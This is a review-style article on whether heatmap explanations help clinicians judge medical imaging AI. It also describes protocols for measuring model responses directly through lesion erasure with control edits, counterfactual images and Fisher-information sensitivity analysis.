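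In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026), Khan, Adams and colleagues showed 47 neurosurgeons an image from pituitary surgery on which an AI had outlined important structures. The surgeons rated five kinds of additional information on a five-point scale. Saliency maps had the lowest average score, 3.62, and maps of the AI's certainty had the highest, 4.18. Khan and colleagues describe saliency maps as the least effective technique overall. When the surgeons ranked the options, saliency maps came fourth of the five, ahead of similar images, and did not rank significantly above the outlines alone.

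Several surgeons couldn't see how the saliency map would help with training or decisions. One objected that it showed where the AI was looking but "not whether it's confident about its predictions". Another complained that it emphasised obvious structures over the areas between them, where surgery is most dangerous.

These opinions concern the idea of a saliency map more than any real one. Khan and colleagues drew the colours by hand on a single still image, so the emphasis on obvious structures came from them rather than from a network. The average score of 3.62 was also above the middle of the scale and not significantly lower than the scores for similar images or for a number expressing how familiar the scene was to the AI.

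Radiologists were somewhat more positive in Wollek, Graf and colleagues' *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023). Three radiologists looked for pneumothorax on 160 chest X-rays, first with a transformer's prediction and then with a saliency map as well. The maps were made with Grad-CAM or with a class-specific version of attention rollout. The radiologists rated 47 per cent of the attention-based maps useful, compared with 39 per cent of the Grad-CAM maps.

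The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A pneumothorax can be a thin strip of air, easy to overlook, so a map that marks its position may save a radiologist time. The surgeons already had outlines around the structures, and a map that also showed their location added little. Even the radiologists' ratings were favourable less than half the time for either method.

Their diagnoses also barely changed. The three radiologists together detected 211 of 330 pneumothoraces (64 per cent) before seeing the maps and 216 (65 per cent) afterwards. Both times, they correctly recognised 126 of 150 images without a pneumothorax. When the transformer missed a pneumothorax, the radiologists found it in 49 of 120 readings before seeing the map and in 51 afterwards, so the maps did almost nothing to correct the effect of wrong predictions.

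The difference in perceived usefulness comes mainly from those wrong predictions. When the transformer was right, the radiologists rated 58 of 120 attention-based maps and 55 of 120 Grad-CAM maps useful. When it was wrong, they rated 41 of 90 attention-based maps and 27 of 90 Grad-CAM maps useful. The ratings don't show whether a map seemed useful in these cases because it exposed the mistake or because it made the mistake convincing.

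### Fifty-one studies with clinicians

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging AI. Thirty-seven of the studies used heatmaps or related methods. The table shows how many studies directly measured each outcome, including studies of other kinds of explanation.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
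| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnosis or decision | 34 | 23 |
| Perceived usefulness | 22 | 20 |
| Protection against wrong predictions | 6 | 2 |

The 23 positive results for decisions overstate what explanations contribute. One came from the study of 35 neurosurgeons, whose improvement was almost entirely due to the prediction. Most of the studies were also small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and only eight had a low risk of bias according to the review. Asking clinicians whether they understand an explanation can't replace testing them either. In one study, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the explanations.

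Only four of the 51 studies took place in prospective clinical settings with real patients. In one, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic and did not change their diagnoses. Another, at three centres, found a significant improvement in diagnosis. Neither result settles whether heatmaps help in practice, especially because the physicians in the first study may have been as indifferent to the predictions as to the maps.

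### The "false hope" argument

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that heatmaps can give doctors false reassurance. As the tumour-cell maps illustrated, doctors cannot see what the model used within a highlighted area, and they tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend relying on thorough validation in different settings and warn against requiring explanations for medical AI. Doctors also prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

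The experiment with hand-drawn boxes supports the concern about reassurance, because plausible boxes made physicians agree faster with both right and wrong advice. The results with the biased pneumonia model suggest a further problem, because most of the harm remained even though the heatmaps highlighted the wrong place.

Defenders of explanations reply that validation has gaps too. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* points out that shortcuts like those of the COVID-19 models can inflate accuracy statistics, which do not show whether a model's predictions have a sound medical basis. The review compares explanations to cockpit instruments, which pilots use while knowing their limits. For example, the maps in Wollek and colleagues' study sometimes highlighted chest tubes instead of the pneumothorax, and the radiologists said afterwards that this helped them understand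 the model's weaknesses.

This reply is convincing for people who develop or audit a model, because they can look through hundreds of maps and then test a suspicion by removing the tubes, but a doctor with one patient and one map can't do either.

Another reply is that heatmaps are the wrong kind of explanation. Ud Din and colleagues find the evidence more encouraging for explanations that use similar cases or medical concepts. In one study they cite, showing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. But that study had only 16 readers, and the improvement is about as small as those in the heatmap studies.

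### What regulators ask for

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires heatmaps. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies many medical devices that use AI as high-risk. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. It also requires that the people overseeing such a system can understand its limits and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

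The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses medical images as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but the exemption does not cover image analysis. According to the University of Michigan, FDA guidance calls for a model's logic to be as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review the reasoning behind its output. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that regulators ask for meaningful information about a system's logic without prescribing a method.

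Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help clinicians catch a model's errors and found no clear benefit. A manufacturer could therefore add a heatmap to show that it takes transparency seriously without ensuring that clinicians can catch those errors.

### Predicting the response to another image

Clinicians who understand a model from its heatmaps should be able to predict how its output would change if, say, an opacity disappeared from the image. The experiments by Jabbour, Rainey, Wollek and their colleagues instead measured whether participants made the right diagnosis, which people can do without understanding the model at all. Zhang and colleagues used altered X-rays, but they asked physicians to spot the alteration, not to predict its effect on the model's output.

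A counterfactual explanation removes some of the guesswork by showing an altered version of the image that reverses the model's prediction. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heatmap. Those shown counterfactual images scored significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, so doctors might respond differently. The image generator may also change several features at once, as the generators in the COVID-19 study did, and viewers could then think the wrong feature reversed the prediction.

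## Measuring the model's response directly

A researcher can test how a network responds to the loss of an opacity by erasing the opacity, running the network again and recording how far the output falls. This needs no heatmap, and it is the kind of repeated querying that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. It is difficult in practice because the edit has to remove the opacity completely and change nothing else.

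### A protocol for the chest X-ray

Suppose that the probability of pneumonia falls from 0.91 to 0.15 when someone erases the opacity. Part of that fall may come from the editing itself. A control edit measures this part, as the random patches did in the COVID-19 swap test. The same tool fills a region of the same shape in healthy lung and leaves the opacity alone. If the control image gets a probability of 0.88, the effect of removing the opacity is

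$$E = p_{\text{control}} - p_{\text{erased}} = 0.88 - 0.15 = 0.73$$

If both edits lowered the probability to 0.15, the effect would be zero, and the network would merely be reacting to the editing.

The position of the control edit affects the result. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, blacked out regions that radiologists had marked and counted how many of a model's correct answers changed. For MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model, 33.5 per cent changed. Blacking out a box of the same size in a corner of the image changed 5.6 per cent, while doing so at an anatomically similar position, usually the mirror image in the other lung, changed 15.3 per cent. The excess over the control was 27.9 or 18.2 percentage points, depending on the control. A corner is too easy a comparison because it contains little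 that a model could use, but the mirrored position may contain disease if both lungs are affected. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) instead reflects the box through the centre of the image, which moves it from the top of one lung to the bottom of the other.

A single edit gives only one point on the network's response curve. Fading the opacity out in steps gives more:

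| Share of the edit applied | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, opacity fading | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Probability, control edit | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

In this invented example, the network hardly responds until half of the opacity is removed. This curve follows one clinically meaningful change, unlike a deletion curve.

Researchers can also add lesions and make them larger. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* describes inserting nodules of chosen sizes into CT scans and computing X-rays from the modified scans, so the size and position of every nodule are known exactly. In *T-SYNTH*'s (2025) simulated breast images, networks detected larger and denser lesions more often.

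The whole procedure then has to cover many patients. If the average effect in 40 patients is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.30, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly

$$0.50 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.30}{\sqrt{40}} = 0.41 \text{ to } 0.59$$

Several X-rays of the same patient are not independent, so the calculation should use one average per patient or resample whole patients, as Lotfinia and colleagues did. The individual effects are worth plotting because an average can hide a group of patients for whom the output did not change.

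### Erased lesions and persistent answers

*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) applied most of this protocol to models that answer questions about images. The 219 images used each showed a lesion and included colonoscopy pictures, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds, and MRI and CT scans. Software erased each lesion by filling in the outlined area plus a five-pixel margin. For the control edit, it filled a region of the same shape elsewhere. The models answered the same yes-or-no question about each version, such as "Is there a polyp in this image?"

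Gurram and colleagues count a lesion as denied if the model answers that it is absent or declines to decide. Their main measure is the evidence sensitivity gap:

$$\mathrm{ESG} = \Pr(\text{denied} \mid \text{erased}) - \Pr(\text{denied} \mid \text{control edit})$$

The gap is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer or that answers that there is no lesion whenever it detects an edit, and 1 for a model whose answer depends entirely on the lesion. The table gives results for three of the nine commercial models, a small open model, and MedScope-4B, a version of that open model that Gurram and colleagues trained on edited images.

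| Model | Lesion images answered correctly (%) | Lesion still reported after erasure (%) | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4 | 41.1 | 0.470 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6 | 58.9 | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8 | 61.6 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.8 | 42.0 | 0.338 |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9 | 9.6 | 0.758 |

The commercial models were almost equally accurate on images with lesions, but their responses to the erasure differed by about 20 percentage points, which accuracy on unedited images would not have revealed. None of the nine commercial models reported a finding when a plain grey picture replaced the image, so the wording of the question does not explain the answers that persisted after the erasure.

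Some of the answers persisted because the erasure had not fully removed the lesion. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images had been edited, examined 36 of the erasures. They judged 20 to be free of the lesion but could still see it in 16, so the erasures failed the study's own criterion that almost no lesions remain visible. The commercial models still reported the lesion 43.3 per cent of the time on the 20 accepted images (95 per cent interval 31.7 to 56.1), compared with 64.6 per cent on the other 16. Incomplete erasure therefore inflates the main result but probably does not account for all of it. This evidence is thin because it comes from only 20 images, each judged by one specialist, and more radiologists are now reading them.

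For MedScope-4B, the 95 per cent interval of the gap on edited images was 0.701 to 0.815. Gurram and colleagues also tested the model on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair showing the same patient with and without a polyp in view. The gap on these was only 0.243, no better than before the training. A model can learn to respond to artificially erased lesions without learning to respond to the real absence of a lesion, so edits like those in its training data are a poor test of how it responds to real images.

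Yes-or-no answers, like diagnostic labels, don't show partial responses. Lotfinia and colleagues also tested a more conventional classifier, which uses only the image and answers yes or no for each finding. Blacking out the marked region changed 6.3 per cent of its correct answers (3.9 to 8.8), compared with 2.8 per cent for the anatomically similar position. Replacing the whole X-ray with another patient's that had the opposite label changed 59.5 per cent. Blacking out the marked region could have weakened the classifier's response without changing its answer, so these results don't establish that it relies mostly on other parts of the X-ray.

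However, the correct answer was "yes" for every X-ray in the blackout test, and this classifier output "yes" for 77 per cent of the questions when given random noise and 84 per cent when given a photograph of a cat. It seems to tend towards "yes" when an image is unfamiliar, so a black rectangle may also have made "yes" more likely. In 176 of the 452 cases, radiologists had marked the finding in more than one place, but the test blacked out only one of them. Erasing every marked area realistically and recording the probabilities would give a clearer answer.

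### Counterfactual images

In the protocol above, a person chooses the edit and then measures the output. For a counterfactual image, software instead alters the scan until the prediction changes. One way to do this is to search through the images that a generator $G$ can produce:

$$\min_z \|G(z) - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad p\big(G(z)\big) < 0.5$$

Here $z$ is the list of numbers that the generator turns into an image, and $p$ is the classifier's probability of disease. The generator is meant to keep the search among realistic scans. Without it, the closest image that reversed the prediction would usually be the original plus invisible noise, as in an adversarial attack. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes two early methods of this kind, Gifsplanation and Generative Visual Rationales.

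Other methods do not use the classifier. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (Murtaza, 2026) trained one network to make abnormal scans look normal and a second to produce a change map, which restores the original scan when added to the normal-looking one. A third network, trained to tell generated scans from real normal ones, checked whether the first network's output looked normal. On brain scans, overlap with the outlined tumours was 91.4 per cent for the change maps and 54.7 per cent for Grad-CAM.

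The change map shows how abnormal scans differ from normal ones, though Murtaza presents it as an explanation of a model's decision. The map would be the same for a classifier that detects tumours and for one that relies on a text marker. The counterfactual is evidence about a particular classifier only if someone runs that classifier on both images.

The generator may also add changes of its own. On Murtaza's scale of how much an area changed, tumours scored 0.67 and normal tissue 0.33. But the printed formula gives high scores to areas that changed little, which would mean that normal tissue changed more than the tumours did. Either way, the generator altered normal tissue, which it should have left unchanged.

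Such side effects can be medically important. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) shows examples of earlier editors changing a patient's apparent age or race while adding oedema to a chest X-ray. If a pneumonia classifier used age as a shortcut, such an edit would change its output, and a researcher would wrongly attribute the change to the oedema.

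Cooke and colleagues' image editor adds a finding to a real X-ray in response to a text prompt. Two readers judged 93 per cent of 800 edited X-rays realistic. Cooke and colleagues then added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and recorded the outputs of four existing models. Adding one disease changed the models' predictions for all the others, which they interpret as shortcut learning.

But the readers also saw an enlarged heart in 92 per cent of the X-rays to which the editor had added oedema, and in 35 to 50 per cent of those with other added findings. A model that reported an enlarged heart after the editor added a lung mass may therefore have been right. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that these combinations were more common than expected and that the editor may make changes no reader can see. They compared each edited X-ray with its unedited original, so the effects they attribute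 to the added disease include the editor's side effects. Passing the original through the same editor with a prompt for a normal X-ray would provide a control.

Another remedy is to paste the edited region back into the original. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, combine the original $x$ and the generator's proposal $y$ through a mask $A$:

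$$x_{\text{edited}} = (1 - A)\,x + A\,y$$

Where the mask is 0, every pixel keeps its original value. In regions that were supposed to stay the same, this reduced the average error from 0.0190 to 0.0075 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Some error remained because the network that draws the mask can include parts of these regions in it.

Afaq and Raza also let a learned mask steer the generator at every step. Of 2,400 requests from 1,200 patients, 93.5 per cent produced a valid edit, 1.7 percentage points more than with pasting alone (95 per cent interval 0.6 to 2.8). Pasting therefore accounts for most of the benefit and is much easier to add to an existing editor, but it can't preserve a realistic relation between the edited region and the rest of the chest. For example, a large pneumothorax can push the heart to one side, and erasing only the air leaves the heart displaced.

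Comparing a model's performance on edited and real images is a stronger check of the edits than judging whether they look realistic. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners and tested them on X-rays from another's. They also edited the original test images to look as if they came from the second manufacturer's scanners. Performance changes on the edited images correlated at 0.93 with those on the real images. For the best simple alteration, extra sharpening, the correlation was 0.30.

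The correlation of 0.93 overstates how finely the edits predict performance. It covers 18 classifiers, nine for each direction of the switch between scanners. Performance fell in one direction and rose in the other, and the edits reproduced this. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was only 0.49. A test that got the direction right for both groups but ranked the classifiers within each group at random would score about 81/153 = 0.53. So the edits seem to predict whether performance will fall on a new scanner, but not which of several similar classifiers will lose the most performance. On mammograms, they also underestimated some losses.

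### Fisher information and small changes

A researcher may also want to know how strongly a network responds to very small changes. Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, calculate this from the network's probabilities. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the logarithm of the probability of class $c$ with respect to the image. The Fisher information matrix is

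$$F(x) = \sum_c p_c\, g_c\, g_c^{\top}$$

For a small change $\delta$ to the image, half the quadratic form approximates the change in the predicted probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F(x)\,\delta$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 if they are the same. With two classes, let $s$ be the difference between their scores. The matrix then simplifies to

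$$F(x) = p_1 p_2\, \nabla s\, \nabla s^{\top}$$

and the change in the probabilities is about $\frac{1}{2} p_1 p_2 (\nabla s \cdot \delta)^2$. Suppose that a faint brightening of the lung raises the score difference by 0.2:

- If the probability was 0.5, the change is ½ × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.005, and the probability rises to 0.55.
- If the probability was 0.99, the change is ½ × 0.0099 × 0.04 ≈ 0.0002, and the probability rises only to 0.992.

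By this measure, the same shift in the score counts 25 times as much when the network is undecided. The method also avoids the problem Srinivas and Fleuret identified in score gradients, because it starts from probabilities.

The full matrix for an image of 256 × 256 pixels has more than four billion entries. Sengupta and Anastasio avoid computing it by working with a much smaller matrix that has one row and one column per class. They then write the image as the sum of two parts, one that lies along the directions to which the network is most sensitive and one that contains the rest.

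For a network with two classes, the only direction that matters is the gradient of the score difference. The sensitive part of the image is a multiple of this gradient, so it has the same pattern as an ordinary gradient map. The new information is the factor $p_1 p_2$, but rescaling the map for display removes it.

In their perturbation experiments, Sengupta and Anastasio trained two kinds of network on retinal scans, chest X-rays with and without enlarged hearts, and brain MRI with artificial signals. They replaced 1, 2 or 3 per cent of the pixels with noise, choosing either those with the highest values in the sensitive part or those with the lowest values in the other part. They then divided the networks' F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) after replacing the lowest-value pixels by the score after replacing the highest-value ones. In every task, their method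 had a higher ratio than six others, including Grad-CAM and a version of SHAP.

The comparison did not include plain gradients, which would have chosen the same sensitive pixels in the two-class tasks. The choice of insensitive pixels may also have helped, because the second part of the image probably looks much like the original. Its lowest values may therefore lie mostly in the dark background, where noise does little harm. For the other methods, the insensitive pixels were those with the lowest values in the same heatmap used to choose the sensitive ones.

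Sengupta and Anastasio also altered images adversarially and found that their sensitive maps changed more than any other method's. For chest X-rays and retinal scans, the correlation between the maps before and after the alteration was close to 0. They warn that this alone is not evidence of faithfulness.

They describe the method as strictly local and say it does not rank parts of the image by their global or causal importance. In the example X-ray, the fall in probability from 0.91 to 0.15 corresponds to a drop of about 4.05 in the score. Even with the exact drop, the formula gives a divergence of 0.67, less than half the true value of 1.44. Erasing the opacity is too large a change for this approximation, so the method cannot replace running the network on the edited image.

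### Predicted and measured effects

If researchers have measured the effects of many edits, they can test whether a heatmap would have predicted them. For a gradient map, the predicted change in the score is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\,(x'_i - x_i)$$

where $x'$ is the edited image. The measured change is $\Delta = S(x') - S(x)$. Comparing the two over many edits shows whether the map gets the size of each effect right, and whether it gets the direction right.

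Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, made such a comparison inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to split the model's internal activity into thousands of features. They then trained two small classifiers, one linear and one a neural network, to recognise from these features whether a film review was positive. After computing attributions for the classifiers, they strengthened each of 116 features in GPT-2 Small and measured how this changed the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". The table gives the rank correlations between the attributions and the measured effects.

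| Attribution method | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| All three methods, linear classifier | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients, neural network | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient times input, neural network | 0.197 | −0.031 |

For size, all the correlations except the last were statistically significant, but even a correlation of 0.279 means the attributions account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the ranks. For direction, none of the correlations differed significantly from zero. For the neural network, attributions from different methods correlated much more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measurements. Similar heatmaps from several methods are therefore weak evidence that any of them predicts the model's response.

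The experiment is a harsh test of the attributions because they explained the small classifiers, while the interventions measured the language model. Differences between the classifiers and the language model may account for some of the disagreement. The linear classifier's weights did predict direction fairly well, with a correlation of 0.410.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences and checked whether the attributions identified the features that had changed. SHAP identified them with an AUROC of 0.792 when they added a phrase expressing sentiment, but only 0.520, close to chance, when they deleted a sentiment word. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. If the attributions came from the edited sentence, a simpler reason may be that a feature that has disappeared leaves little to attribute. This would also apply to the heatmap of an X-ray from which someone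 has erased an opacity. The study covers one small language model and one task, so image classifiers may behave differently, but the same comparison would be easy to run on them.

### Showing maps beside the measurements

Researchers can still use heatmaps alongside a measured response. *MAM-E* describes painting artificial lesions into healthy mammograms, running a lesion classifier on the edited images, and computing Grad-CAM, gradient and occlusion maps for the same images. No radiologist had evaluated the lesions, so the experiment was only preliminary, but the design is useful because the researcher knows what changed in each image.

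A figure of this kind needs the original, the erased image and the control edit side by side, with the network's output under each. The heatmaps should all be for the same class and use the same colour scale. A difference map shows what changed between two heatmaps, and is easiest to read with one colour for increases, another for decreases and white for zero. For Grad-CAM, the subtraction should use the values from before the final ReLU, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero and hides changes among them.

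Here are invented map values for three places in the example X-ray:

| Image | Output | Opacity | Same place in the other lung | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Opacity erased | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Control edit | 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Difference, erased minus original | −0.76 | −0.7 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Difference, control minus original | −0.03 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |

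The map's value in the other lung rises by 0.2 after the control edit, although there is no disease there and the output hardly changes. The editing alone could therefore explain a change of that size elsewhere in the map. The value at the opacity falls by much more, 0.7, and the output falls with it.

The figure should also include the difference between the images themselves, as Murtaza's does, so that readers can spot unintended edits. To avoid picking flattering examples, researchers could choose the patients with the smallest, median and largest measured effects.
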